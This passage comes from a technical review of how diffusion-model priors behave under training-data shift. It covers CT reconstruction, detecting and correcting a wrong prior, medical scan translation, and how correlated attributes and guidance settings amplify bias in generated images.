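The results also depend on the solver. DPS returns a random draw from the posterior, and even an exact draw has on average twice the squared error of the posterior mean, which lowers PSNR by 3 dB. PnP-Flow, a solver built on flow matching (a close relative of diffusion), was trained on the same celebrity faces and had a slightly higher PSNR than WCRR on all four animal tasks. So I wouldn't generalize from the table to all large generative priors.

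The methods differed most clearly when Denker and colleagues hid a large block of the face. On celebrity photographs, DPS and DiffPIR, a solver that alternates denoising with steps that fit the measurement, completed the face plausibly, while the small regularisers left a smooth blur. On a photograph of a cat, DiffPIR filled the gap with a human face, while the small regularisers again left a blur. The blur is obviously unfinished, and Denker and colleagues consider it the safer failure for scientific or medical images.

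The main experiment keeps the test fixed and changes the training data, which avoids the problem of harder test images. The task was to reconstruct slices of walnuts from simulated X-ray projections, as in computed tomography (CT). The table shows PSNR in dB with 32 projection angles.

| Training images | WCRR | LSR | DiffPIR | PnP-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walnuts | 29.07 | 31.86 | 30.90 | 31.24 |
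| CT scans of human organs | 28.27 | 26.61 | 21.44 | 22.38 |
| Synthetic ellipses | 27.44 | 25.17 | 24.70 | 24.08 |
| Celebrity faces | 26.47 | 29.37 | 27.57 | 24.09 |

The smallest model lost at most 2.6 dB, while DiffPIR lost 9.5 dB with the organ scans. For three of the four methods, photographs of faces made a better prior for walnuts than CT scans of organs did. The exception, WCRR, barely depended on the training set. Denker and colleagues suspect that rich, varied training images matter for the larger models. Scale alone didn't solve the problem, since Stable Diffusion 3.0, prompted for a CT image of a walnut, reached 26.78 dB, less than DiffPIR with a model trained on faces.

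A user could not have spotted these failures by checking the fit to the measurement. Denker and colleagues divide the squared misfit of a reconstruction by that of the true image, so a value well above 1 suggests a bad reconstruction. DiffPIR with the organ model scored 0.35, which means that its badly wrong reconstruction fitted the noisy measurement better than the true image of the walnut did.

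A rich measurement also helps only if the solver uses it fully. With 128 angles, no noise and the correct walnut prior, LSR reached 45.8 dB and PnP-Flow 45.4, but DPS reached only 27.1. This partly reconciles the benchmark with the results of Jia and colleagues, whose main baseline was DPS. But DMPlug, the noise-search method they refined, failed on walnuts even with a walnut prior (19.7 dB at 32 angles), and lost 5.2 dB on deblurring between celebrity and animal faces. Their refinements improved on DMPlug by at most about 1 dB in their own tests. The robustness they found may therefore depend on the photographs and tasks they chose.

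Large priors had an advantage when the error was in $A$ instead of the training data. Denker and colleagues shifted each projection angle by up to 0.7 degrees, while the solvers still used the original angles. At 128 angles, PnP-Flow with a walnut prior that matched the test images still reached 31.9 dB, compared with 31.5 dB for LSR and 29.3 dB for WCRR.

### Detecting the shift from measurements alone

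Someone with only blurred or incomplete images can't compare them directly with the training set. Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models*, estimate the shift by comparing two models' scores. Let $p$ be the distribution of the images in use and $q$ that of the training images. With $p_\sigma$ and $q_\sigma$ for the same distributions after adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

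$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla\log p_\sigma(x_\sigma) - \nabla\log q_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big\|^2\,\sigma\,d\sigma.$$

This is the link between divergence and score error behind the shift bound, now used to measure a shift. The average runs over clean images from $p$ with noise added. Shoushtari and colleagues replace them with measurements in four steps:

1. Map each measurement back into image space, leaving zeros where it contains no information.
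2. Add diffusion noise to the part that was measured.
3. Feed the result to both models and take the difference between their scores.
4. Average over measurements and noise levels, giving more weight to image components that the measurements rarely capture.

The method requires measurements that together cover the whole image, so it would not work with a camera that has a permanent blind spot. The measurement operators must also share a set of basis directions, as they do in random pixel masking and undersampled magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

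In one test, the estimate from 20 measurements was 2.10, compared with 1.97 from clean images. Strong measurement noise had little effect on the estimate. When the images were human faces, the method ranked a model trained on painted portraits as closer to them than models trained on animals or microscope images, even with only 20% of the image visible. It also reproduced the gaps between brain scans and scans of knees or prostates.

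But step 3 needs a model of the target domain. Anyone who has a good one would normally use it for the reconstruction and not need to measure the other model's error. The estimate is more useful as a justification for adapting a model, since it shows that partial measurements contain information about the score error.

### Adapting the model

Shoushtari and colleagues fine-tuned their animal-face model on incomplete measurements of human faces, without any clean human faces. They then used DPS to fill in missing patches in slightly noisy images with 80% of each image visible. PSNR rose from 25.84 dB to 26.14 dB after adaptation on 64 measurements and to 26.52 dB on 128. A model trained on human faces reached 28.36 dB, so adapting on 128 measurements closed about a quarter of the gap in PSNR. It closed about half the gap in LPIPS. With 90% visible and no noise, adaptation closed only a ninth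 of the PSNR gap. The gains were modest and required a batch of measurements from the new domain.

Often only one observation is available. Deep diffusion image prior (DDIP) methods adapt the denoiser to that observation during sampling. The denoiser estimates a clean image, the solver applies $A$ to it and compares the result with $y$, and a few training steps adjust the network's weights to reduce the mismatch. Sampling then continues with the adjusted network. Wang and Bouman (2026), in *When the Prior Is Wrong*, describe the drawbacks. The network can overfit the noise in the observation, so the method needs careful tuning. After the adjustment, the network's output may no longer be the score of any consistent distribution. The method also needs the measurement to conflict with the prior, because if the original model can already fit $y$ with a wrong image, there is hardly any mismatch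 to learn from.

Patch-based priors model small pieces of an image separately, which weakens associations between distant parts. Such a prior can't force a whole human face to appear around a pair of eyes. Wang and Bouman cite work in which patch priors did better on unfamiliar images, but note that someone has to choose the patch size and that the method helps only if the prior's error is in global structure. It would do little to correct a misleading texture within a patch.

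Wang and Bouman tested both approaches on a seismic problem, inferring underground structure from the arrival times of earthquake waves. The prior came from simulated ground with flat layers, but the true ground also contained an elliptical chamber. DDIP, the patch prior and a combination of the two all detected something there but reconstructed it as a diffuse shape. Replacing the prior with one from more complicated simulated geology added features that weren't in the ground.

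### Relaxing the prior in a chosen direction

Wang and Bouman's own method, PIVOT, begins with a specific suspicion about the prior, for instance that the simulations left out magma chambers. They add the suspected feature to the training images with a random strength $a$ between 0 (the original prior) and 1. A diffusion model learns from these images with $a$ as its condition. As with classifier-free guidance, the same network also learns the unconditional distribution, which here is the mixture over all strengths. For a new measurement, PIVOT draws reconstructions under this mixture and calculates which strengths would best account for them:

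$$p(a \mid y) \;\propto\; p(a)\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\mathrm{mix}}(x\mid y)}\!\left[\frac{p(x \mid a)}{p_{\mathrm{mix}}(x)}\right].$$

One round of sampling covers every strength, but each new suspicion requires training another model.

Wang and Bouman first checked the calculation on a 1,000-dimensional mixture of 100 Gaussians with 250 measured values, where the exact answer is known. PIVOT recovered it with about 1,000 calls to the denoiser per sample. When the suspected change affected only directions that the measurement doesn't capture, $p(a \mid y)$ was flat, as it should be. In the seismic test, PIVOT found the chamber, estimated its strength accurately, and didn't detect one when it was absent. On a very different, finely detailed terrain, it found little support for a chamber even though the prior was plainly wrong, so a low strength means only that the data don't support this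 particular correction.

Wang and Bouman applied PIVOT to M87*, the black hole that the Event Horizon Telescope observed in 2017. The telescope measures so little of the image that the reconstruction depends heavily on the prior, which comes from physical simulations. They tested for two suspected features, an additional compact source of light and an elliptical ring. For comparison, they ran PIVOT on 64 simulated observations that matched the original prior.

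On the four observing days, the estimated strength of the additional light exceeded that of 62, 62, 61 and 57 of the 64 simulations. The light always appeared southwest of the ring, where it could belong to a jet. This is suggestive, but the four days show the same object through almost the same telescopes, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results. Wang and Bouman also caution that a high strength doesn't rule out other explanations. DDIP and the patch prior missed the feature because the original prior already fitted the data reasonably well. For the elliptical ring, the estimated strength was often high even when the simulated ring was round, so the measurements can't establish whether the real ring is elliptical.

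PIVOT requires someone to guess the right kind of error beforehand. A badly chosen family of changes can improve the fit to the measurement while making the unmeasured part of the image worse.

### Tumours added or erased in translation

Medical image translation predicts what one type of scan would look like from another. For example, a model may turn a FLAIR scan, a type of MRI in which many lesions stand out, into a T1 scan, which shows anatomy well. This saves scanning time but is risky if the two training collections contain different patients.

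Suppose half the patients in the FLAIR collection have tumours and only 10% of those in the T1 collection do. If no patient appears in both, the training algorithm has no pairs to learn from and typically pushes the translated FLAIR scans to resemble the T1 collection as a whole. To match that collection perfectly, a model would have to show tumours in only 10% of its output, so it would have to erase them from the scans of at least four in five patients who have them. A perfect match in the opposite direction would require adding tumours to the scans of at least 40 of every 90 healthy patients. Disease is confounded with scan type in this data, so the training objective rewards the model for reproducing the association.

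The 2025 review *Hallucinations in medical devices* cites a translation model that added tumours to T1 images when the FLAIR originals had none. It also warns that invented content "must be expected" when a model translates scans of a disease that was absent from its training data.

Diffusion models that learn from paired scans of the same patients don't have to match two unrelated collections, but the frequency of disease in the training data still affects the output when the input is ambiguous. For example, if a faint spot is three times as likely with a lesion as without one, and half the training patients had lesions, a perfectly trained model would draw a lesion in 75% of its samples. In a clinic where 2% of patients have lesions, the correct figure is about 6%. Each sample would look like a sharp, ordinary scan, so a doctor who saw only one couldn't tell that the model was uncertain.

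Averaging many samples would at least make the lesion fainter, though at 75% of its strength instead of 6%. *Regression is all you need for medical image translation* (2025) tests averaging for a different purpose, to suppress the noise that diffusion sampling adds. Its framework can either average samples or predict the target scan in a single denoising step, and it concludes that full diffusion sampling brings no systematic benefit for medical image translation. This weakens the case for full sampling, which risks sharp but invented detail. However, the study compares accuracy in general, not the effect of training collections with different rates of disease.

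*Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models* (2025) removes lesions on purpose. It uses a diffusion model to turn a brain scan with disease into an estimate of the same brain without it, so that the difference between the two images shows where the lesion is. On scans with artificial lesions, where the healthy original exists, the researchers use standard software to outline the brain's structures in the original and generated images, then compare the outlines. On real scans of stroke patients, they check whether the difference image picks out the lesion. Both checks would also suit a translation model, except that it should preserve the lesion.

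## How correlated attributes in the training data reach the images

A prompt, like a poor measurement, leaves most of the image unspecified. For example, the prompt "old" doesn't specify a gender, but nearly every generated face will show one, and how often each gender appears depends on the training data.

### The sum over what the prompt leaves out

Call the attribute in the prompt $C_1$ and the one the prompt leaves out $C_2$. Gaudi and colleagues prove that a model with a perfect fit to its training data samples from

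$$p_\theta(X \mid C_1) = \sum_{c_2} p(X \mid C_1, c_2)\; p_{\text{train}}(c_2 \mid C_1).$$

The proof relies on the label hiding that classifier-free guidance requires. With several attributes, developers hide each label separately, so that one network learns the images for every subset of labels, including the subset that contains only $C_1$. The factor $p(X \mid C_1, c_2)$ describes what the faces in one cell of the table look like, which the proof takes to be the same in training and in use. The training correlation enters only through the last factor. For the request "old" in the face example, the sum is

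$$p_\theta(X \mid \text{old}) = 0.95\; p(X \mid \text{old, man}) + 0.05\; p(X \mid \text{old, woman}),$$

while the uniform target would put 0.5 in both places. If the user asks for "old, woman", there is nothing left to sum over and the training frequencies drop out. In theory, then, the correlation affects only requests that leave gender open.

The same sum in terms of scores shows when the correlation acts during sampling:

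$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid \text{old}) = \sum_{g} p_t(g \mid x_t, \text{old})\; \nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid \text{old}, g).$$

At the start, $x_t$ is almost pure noise, so the weights are close to 0.95 for men and 0.05 for women. As a face takes shape, the weight shifts to whichever gender the image already resembles, and by the last steps the training table has little effect.

### Three training sets of coloured digits

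The three models that Gaudi and colleagues trained on coloured digits can test this. Ten digits and ten colours give 100 possible digit-colour pairs. With uniform support, every pair is equally common. With non-uniform support, every pair still occurs, but each digit has two preferred colours, which account for about 25% of its images each, while the other eight account for about 6.25% each. With partial support, only the preferred colours remain, one for the digit 9 and two for each other digit, so the training set contains 19 of the 100 pairs. The non-uniform setting is mild compared with the face data, because a preferred colour is four times as common as another colour, whereas old men outnumber old women 19 to 1.

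The non-uniform data provide a direct test of the sum. It predicts that a model given only the digit 4 should reproduce the colours of the training 4s, whose entropy is 3.0 bits, equivalent to eight equally common colours. The generated colours had an entropy of 1.71 bits, equivalent to about three. Separate models for digit and colour gave 1.82 bits, so the loss of variety doesn't come from sharing one network. This result covers only one digit, but it suggests that generated images can be less varied than the sum predicts.

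### Joint and marginal sampling

There are two ways to request a green 4. Joint sampling gives the network both labels at once. Marginal sampling runs the network with "4" alone, with "green" alone and with no label, then combines the three scores:

$$s(x_t, 4) + s(x_t, \text{green}) - s(x_t, \varnothing).$$

Marginal sampling is more flexible, because each attribute has its own weight. A developer can strengthen a smile without changing anything else in the request, or subtract the score for green to get a 4 in any other colour. But it needs the attributes to be independent once the image is known:

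$$p(C_1, C_2 \mid X) = p(C_1 \mid X)\, p(C_2 \mid X).$$

Bayes' rule then gives $p(X \mid C_1, C_2) \propto p(X \mid C_1)\,p(X \mid C_2)/p(X)$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the combination of three scores above.

Gaudi and colleagues report two measures. The first, the conformity score, is the percentage of generated images in which a classifier finds all the requested attributes. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sides of the independence equation, which is the average KL divergence of each side from their midpoint and is zero if the equation holds. To obtain the probabilities in that equation, they add noise to a real image and test how well the network predicts the noise under each possible label, treating labels with smaller errors as more probable.

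| Measure | Uniform support | Non-uniform support | Partial support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, joint sampling (%) | 99.98 | 99.98 | 33.14 |
| Conformity, marginal sampling (%) | 98.15 | 86.10 | 7.40 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.16 | 0.30 | 2.75 |

Rare pairs did not lower the joint score here, but pairs missing from training cut it by two thirds, to 33.14%. The model may have done even worse on the missing pairs than this score indicates. The paper's general definition averages the score over all 100 pairs, though its description of the experiments suggests that the partial-support scores cover only unseen pairs. If the 33.14% includes the 19 training pairs, and the model got all of those right, it succeeded on only about 17% of the unseen ones.

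For a given training set, joint and marginal sampling use the same network and the same requests, and differ only in how the scores are combined. Marginal sampling scored 1.8 points lower than joint sampling with uniform support, 13.9 lower with non-uniform support and 25.7 lower with partial support. The non-uniform model could draw a green 4 almost perfectly when it received both labels, so the loss of 13.9 points must come from the separate scores for "4" and "green". Training a separate network for each attribute didn't solve the problem, because each network still learned from the same correlated data. Those networks scored 96.40% with uniform support, 82.61% with non-uniform support and 10.85% with partial support.

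The divergence rises as the marginal scores fall, which fits the diagnosis of broken independence. Its absolute size is hard to interpret because a Jensen–Shannon divergence between two probability distributions can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ (or 1 in bits), yet the table contains 2.75. The formula in the paper divides by an average over labels when it should divide by a sum, which would inflate all the values for the digits by the same factor but leave the ranking of the three settings unchanged.

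### Where independence breaks

On a clean image of a digit, the digit and its colour are both plainly visible. Each has a probability of practically 1, so the independence equation holds whatever the training frequencies were. When $x_t$ is almost pure noise, the image gives no information about the attributes, and the probabilities return to those in the training table. The equation then fails if the attributes were correlated in training. In the face example, the probability of "old, woman" is 0.025, while the product of the separate probabilities is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the joint distribution and the product is about 0.14 at this noise level and falls to zero on clean images.

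We can place the average face for each combination of age and gender at a corner of a square, with age running from −1 (young) to 1 (old) and gender from −1 (man) to 1 (woman). In the first sampling steps, when the noise is heavy, the combined score points towards the average "old" face plus the average "woman" face minus the average of all faces.

| Training data | Average "old" face | Average "woman" | Average of all faces | Combined |
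|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 95% correlation | (1, −0.9) | (−0.9, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) |

When a user asks for an old woman, the sampler moves toward one from the start if the training data is uniform. If age and gender are correlated in the data, it first moves toward a point close to the average of all faces, because the male traits in "old" and the young traits in "woman" nearly cancel the requested ones. Later steps can partly correct this, since combinations of age and gender become easier to tell apart as the noise decreases.

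Gaudi and colleagues conclude from the divergence of 0.16 with uniform support that diffusion models break independence even when all pairs appear equally often in the training data. Part of that divergence may not come from learning, because two independent attributes can become dependent given a noisy image that both helped to produce. For example, if a faint smear could be either a red 1 or a green 7, learning that it is red tells you the digit. The researchers measured the divergence at noise steps 300 to 600 of 1,000, where such ambiguities are likely, so even a perfect model might not have scored zero.

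### When a combination never occurs

Rare pairs distort the separate scores, but a missing pair also leaves the joint request undetermined, because the loss puts no constraint on it.

Gaudi and colleagues work through a case small enough to solve exactly. Two attributes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, each take the value −1 or 1, and each combination produces a cluster of points around the corresponding corner of a square. The training data lack the cluster at (1, 1), so $C_1 = 1$ occurs only in the cluster at (1, −1), and $C_2 = 1$ only in the cluster at (−1, 1). When the sampler combines the separate scores for $C_1 = 1$ and $C_2 = 1$ to request (1, 1), the generated points gather around (0, 0), halfway between these two clusters. If the training data had no old women, every old person in them would be a man and every woman would be young, so a request for an old woman would produce something between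 an old man and a young woman.

The three observed clusters are enough to find the fourth if changing $C_1$ has the same effect for both values of $C_2$. Adding the centres (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and subtracting (−1, −1) then gives the fourth centre, (1, 1). The training data cannot confirm this assumption because they lack the fourth cluster. The CoInD training loss builds in a similar assumption.

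Similar mixing occurred in photographs. Gaudi and colleagues removed all smiling men from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled by attribute, and trained a model on the rest. When they used both labels to request a smiling man, only 2.51% of the images showed one. Marginal sampling raised the share to 10.55%. They then started from images of unsmiling men and gradually increased the weight on the smile. The smiles became wider, but the faces also gained long hair, earrings and makeup. Everyone who smiled in the training set was a woman, so $p_{\text{train}}(\text{woman} \mid \text{smiling}) = 1$, and the score for "smiling" included other features that distinguished women from men.

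Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, found the leak in the opposite direction. They removed blond women from the same collection, so every blond person in the training set was a man. When they asked the model for blond women, it produced images with male traits such as beards. The conformity score was 96.58% for a model trained on all four combinations and 41.33% for the model trained without blond women. The divergence rose from 0.37 to 1.68.

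A large pretrained model has usually seen the missing combination before. Gaudi and colleagues took Stable Diffusion, whose original training images almost certainly included many smiling men, and fine-tuned it on the photographs without them. The prompt "photo of a smiling male celebrity" still worked in 56.57% of cases. Earlier exposure helped much less when they combined the model's scores for separate "smiling" and "male" prompts: the success rate fell to 14.19%, and the faces had features such as thinner eyebrows.

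### What the argument assumes about the attributes

The training correlation is an error only under some assumption about how the attributes relate in the world. Gaudi and colleagues assume that the attributes are independent in the world and that none of them causes another. They also require each attribute to leave its own trace in the image, so that it can be recovered from the image. Gender and smiling come close to meeting this requirement, since the classifier recognised gender in 98.2% of real photographs and smiling in 92.1%. A hat covering someone's hair would violate it for hair colour, and a clean photograph would then be ambiguous in the same way as a noisy one.

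Age and grey hair violate the first requirement, because ageing turns hair grey. If 80% of old people have grey hair, both in the training set and in the world, then the factor $p_{\text{train}}(\text{grey} \mid \text{old}) = 0.8$ is correct, and a model that gave grey hair to only half of its old faces would be wrong. Forcing the two attributes to be independent would make the model give teenagers grey hair as often as pensioners. Gaudi and colleagues exclude causally related attributes from both papers, although they acknowledge in the one on synthetic data that people may want to control such attributes in practice.

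A correlation is often partly causal and partly due to how the data were selected. If 95% of the old people in the training set had grey hair and the true figure were 80%, the right correction would lower the share to 80%, not 50%, but nobody can determine the true figure from the training set.

When editing an image, it matters which attribute causes the other. Someone who makes a face older expects greyer hair, but someone who makes the hair grey may want the face to stay young. Editing with the score for "grey hair" also adds wrinkles, because the score comes from $p(X \mid \text{grey})$ and most grey-haired people in the data are old. The model couldn't learn from more data of the same kind which edit should also change the other attribute, because the joint frequencies of age and hair colour would be the same if grey hair caused ageing.

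### When unseen combinations succeed

Models can sometimes generate attribute combinations that are missing from the training data. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with one object and six labeled attributes, a plain diffusion model produced unseen combinations correctly 95.88% of the time with joint sampling and 51.56% with marginal sampling. Gaudi and colleagues write that such successes happen "by accident rather than design". The loss doesn't guarantee them, but a 96% success rate needs an explanation.

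One explanation is the variety of combinations in training. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small diffusion models on simple coloured shapes. They varied the share of shape–colour pairs in the training set while keeping the total number of images fixed. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose with the share of pairs, even though the model saw fewer images of each. More images per pair brought no consistent gain. In a further experiment with about 15,000 images per model, they counted how many colours each shape appeared in:

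| Colours per shape in training, on average | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 | near 40% |
| 4 | 59–100% |
| 6 or more | 100% |

This count may also explain the failures above. In the partial digit data, each digit came in about two colours, and the joint conformity score was 33%, not far from the 40% here, though the images and models differ. Although the face experiments included three of the four combinations, each attribute had only two values, so "smiling" occurred with just one gender, and the training data never showed smiles varying independently of gender.

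Greater variety in the training data didn't help with every pair of attributes. When Sethi and colleagues combined shape with the number of objects, the accuracy for shape stayed between 10% and 14%, even with 75% of the combinations in training. Many of the generated objects touched and merged into one, which made both attributes hard to measure. Accuracy also depended on each requested value being within the training range. Requesting a position outside that range lowered the accuracy for size from nearly 100% to 8.9%, even though the requested sizes were familiar.

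*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more complicated scenes, where accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers held out more of them, especially for spatial relations. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 images helped only a little. According to the paper, earlier successes involved single objects with continuous attributes such as size, where the training values cover the possible combinations densely. Real collections of photographs rarely cover combinations that densely.

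The type of model also affects how well it generates combinations of attributes missing from its training data. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared a diffusion transformer with MaskGIT, a generator that assembles images from a fixed set of discrete codes. Both learned from four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smiling in CelebA. The diffusion model generated a convincing unsmiling blond man, a combination it had not seen, while MaskGIT's attempt was badly distorted. In further experiments on simple shapes, which changed one component at a time, the largest improvement came from predicting continuous values instead of discrete codes, with or without diffusion.

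Their success with faces seems to conflict with the 2.51% for smiling men. Incomplete labels may explain some of the difference. When Farid and colleagues hid each label in 10% of cases, their diffusion model failed on several unseen combinations of shapes. Replacing exact values with coarse categories also weakened the model, and doing both weakened it most. They saw the same behaviour with attributes described in text. Gaudi and colleagues hid labels in 20% of cases for the digits and 30% for the blond faces, since marginal sampling needs a network that works with some labels missing. The sum over $c_2$ suggests why hiding labels hurts. Whenever the gender label is hidden, the network can lower its loss by associating "blond" with a man's face. Ordinary captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so they should have a similar effect.

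*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) compares models that could generate scenes with more objects than any training scene contained with models that could not. In the successful models, the score at each pixel depended on only a few other pixels and a few of the conditions. The failing models lacked this property, and enforcing it made one of them succeed. That intervention is much stronger evidence that the property enables generalization than the comparison alone. The result may not carry over to faces, though. Separate objects occupy separate parts of a scene, whereas age and gender both affect the skin, hair and shape of the same face, so the score at most pixels has to depend on both.

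## Why generated images can be more biased than the training data

Researchers have repeatedly reported image generators whose output is more lopsided than their training data, even though a diffusion model is trained to match its data and so should reproduce the same proportions. They may have compared the output with the wrong part of the training data. The sampling procedure may also change the proportions after training, or the network may have learned the wrong proportions. All of these can happen in the same model, so measuring the gap isn't enough to identify its cause.

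### Comparing with the wrong captions

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied gender in Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations. They wrote four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt. For comparison, they drew 500 images per occupation from LAION, the public collection of captioned web images that Stable Diffusion learned from, choosing at random among those whose captions named the occupation. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, judged the gender in both sets. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

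$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|,$$

which is positive when the generated images are further from an even split. Leaving out occupations whose majority gender changed, they found an average of 12.57 percentage points.

But the captions differ from the prompts. About 60% of the captions state the person's gender, and their writers mention it more often when it is unexpected. The captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics and only 30% of male ones. The prompts never give a gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that don't either, and those captions have lost most of their women. Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of the mechanics in the training images are women. Among captions without gender words, their share is

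$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.32}{0.25 \times 0.32 + 0.75 \times 0.70} \approx 0.13.$$

A model that reproduced this share exactly would appear to amplify the bias by 12 points. Seshadri and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on engineers. Women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, but also only 10% of the training images whose captions had no gender words.

The same word can also mean different things in captions and prompts. In the training data, "president" often refers to the head of a company or club, whereas the images generated from the prompt mostly showed heads of state. To reduce such differences, the researchers used a separate language model to select the 500 captions for each occupation that were closest in meaning to the prompt.

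| Training captions used for comparison | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The remainder depended heavily on the prompt's wording. In version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For two of the four prompts, the remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

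They then removed the mismatch by using the training captions themselves as prompts, and the average amplification fell to 0.68 points. That average understates the model's contribution because some captions, such as "young female mechanic", specify gender, and the generated gender matched those captions 98.41% of the time. Captions without gender words give a better estimate, 2.05 points. This is about a sixth of the original figure but still statistically distinguishable from zero, so the mismatch does not explain all of the amplification.

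Most of the reported amplification was therefore a measurement error, if the question is whether Stable Diffusion reproduces its training data. But someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men in ten pictures sees the same result whether the cause is a shortage of female engineers in the data or the habit of writing "female engineer" in captions.

### How guidance shifts the proportions

Classifier-free guidance plausibly causes some of the remaining amplification, since users normally run Stable Diffusion with it. At each noise level, the guided score is the score of a density proportional to $p_t(x_t)\,p_t(c \mid x_t)^{1+w}$, where $w = 0$ means no guidance.

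Take the request "old" in the face example, at a noise level where the picture already shows a gender but no sign of age. In the training data, 95% of men and 5% of women are old, and half of all faces are men. With $w = 1$, the share of men under the tilted density is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95^2}{0.5 \times 0.95^2 + 0.5 \times 0.05^2} \approx 0.997.$$

The odds have risen from 19:1 to 361:1. The network's scores are perfect in this example, so the sampling rule causes the entire change.

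Applying the same tilt to the distribution of clean images would leave the share of men at 95%. A clear photograph of an old woman is as recognisably old as one of an old man, so $p(\text{old} \mid x)$ is close to 1 for both. The amplification arises because sampling fixes the gender while the age is still unclear, when being male counts as evidence of being old.

Real guided sampling passes through all the noise levels and may not end at either figure. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that this is because multiplying two noised densities is not the same as adding noise to their product. The guided scores at successive noise levels therefore don't belong to one clean distribution that gradually becomes noisier.

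*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that the result also depends on the sampler. DDPM (Ho and colleagues) adds fresh noise at each step, while DDIM is usually run without it. Under guidance, the two samplers generate different distributions, and neither is the tilted one. In the limit of very small steps, guided DDPM alternates between denoising towards the ordinary conditional distribution and sharpening towards a tilted one. *What does guidance do?* (2024) proves that guided sampling does not produce the tilted distribution. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) shows that, on a mixture of Gaussians, strong guidance makes the clusters too narrow and moves some samples to places where the data have little probability. The 99.7% figure therefore indicates the direction of the effect but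 only roughly its size.

Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes the requested images from the average of all images, so it doesn't exaggerate every majority. If men made up 95% of the lawyers in a dataset but 97% of all the people in it, the same tilt at $w = 1$ would lower the share of men among generated lawyers to about 92%.

Roos and colleagues observed this in Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that each have a preferred background colour. At $w = 12$, guidance pushed the colours away from the average, which is grey, and towards pure tones such as red and green. The digits 0 to 5, whose preferred colours are pure tones, followed their training correlation more closely than before. Because the preferred colour of the digit 9 was grey, the digit lost that colour entirely.

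A cleaner test used only two digits, one mostly on red and one mostly on green. The share of generated digits on their usual colour rose with the guidance weight. It was below the training share at low weights with few steps, and above it at high weights. The share of majority combinations also rose with guidance on the face dataset, but the paper gives the training share there as both 95% and 99.5%. If 98% of the generated faces had majority combinations, that would be amplification under the first figure and a reduction under the second.

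### Step count and injected noise

Like guidance, the number of denoising steps can affect bias. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of steps, from 6 to 250. The share of men varied between 94.9% and 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps, so women went from about 5% of the lawyers to just over 1%. This difference is too large to be due to chance, since even the smallest sample, 673 images at 250 steps, has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. A score that predicts how much people will like an image levelled off after relatively few steps, while the share of men kept rising, so the extra steps made the images less balanced without a matching gain in quality.

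These results don't establish amplification because there is no training baseline for lawyers. If the training share were 99%, every setting would have reduced the bias. The prompt also uses the "portrait photo" wording that had the largest unexplained gap in the study of occupations.

In the smaller models, the step count mattered only when the sampler injected fresh noise. One model was trained on ten digits, with 90% of the images on their digit's preferred colour. When noise was injected, the share of generated images on the preferred colour was below 90% with few steps and above 90% with many. Injecting more noise also increased the bias. Noise injected at the very start or in the final steps had almost no effect, because the colour is decided in between. In a sequence of partly denoised digits, the background colour was recognisable while the picture was still very noisy.

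Roos and colleagues suggest that injected noise makes an image jump between paths, and that a jump is more likely to end on a majority combination because most paths lead to one. This can't be the whole explanation, because jumps in the two directions cancel when the scores are exact and the steps are small, leaving the proportions unchanged. In the face example, an "old woman" path is more likely to turn into an "old man" path than the reverse, but there are 19 times as many "old man" paths to start from.

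If extra noise raises the share above the training level, either the steps are too coarse or the learned scores are wrong. The excess appeared at high step counts, where errors from coarse steps should be small, which suggests the scores are wrong. With few steps, numerical errors probably matter, and Roos and colleagues think these errors help by pushing images off their usual paths early on. Stable Diffusion doesn't fully fit this explanation, because its share of men changed with the step count even when the sampler injected no noise.

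These results make it hard to say what proportions a model has "learned". Roos and colleagues propose measuring them in images generated with a very large number of steps, since this solves the denoising equation most accurately. But even with that many steps, two samplers that differ only in injected noise can give different shares. A reported percentage is only meaningful together with the guidance weight, the sampler and the step count.

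### Proportions that the network learns wrongly

Removing the prompt and guidance helps isolate errors in learning. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on celebrity faces from CelebA and on fashion photographs without labels, which also avoids searching for matching captions. They generated 10,000 images from each model and used the same classifier to label these and held-out real images, so that the classifier's systematic errors would largely cancel.

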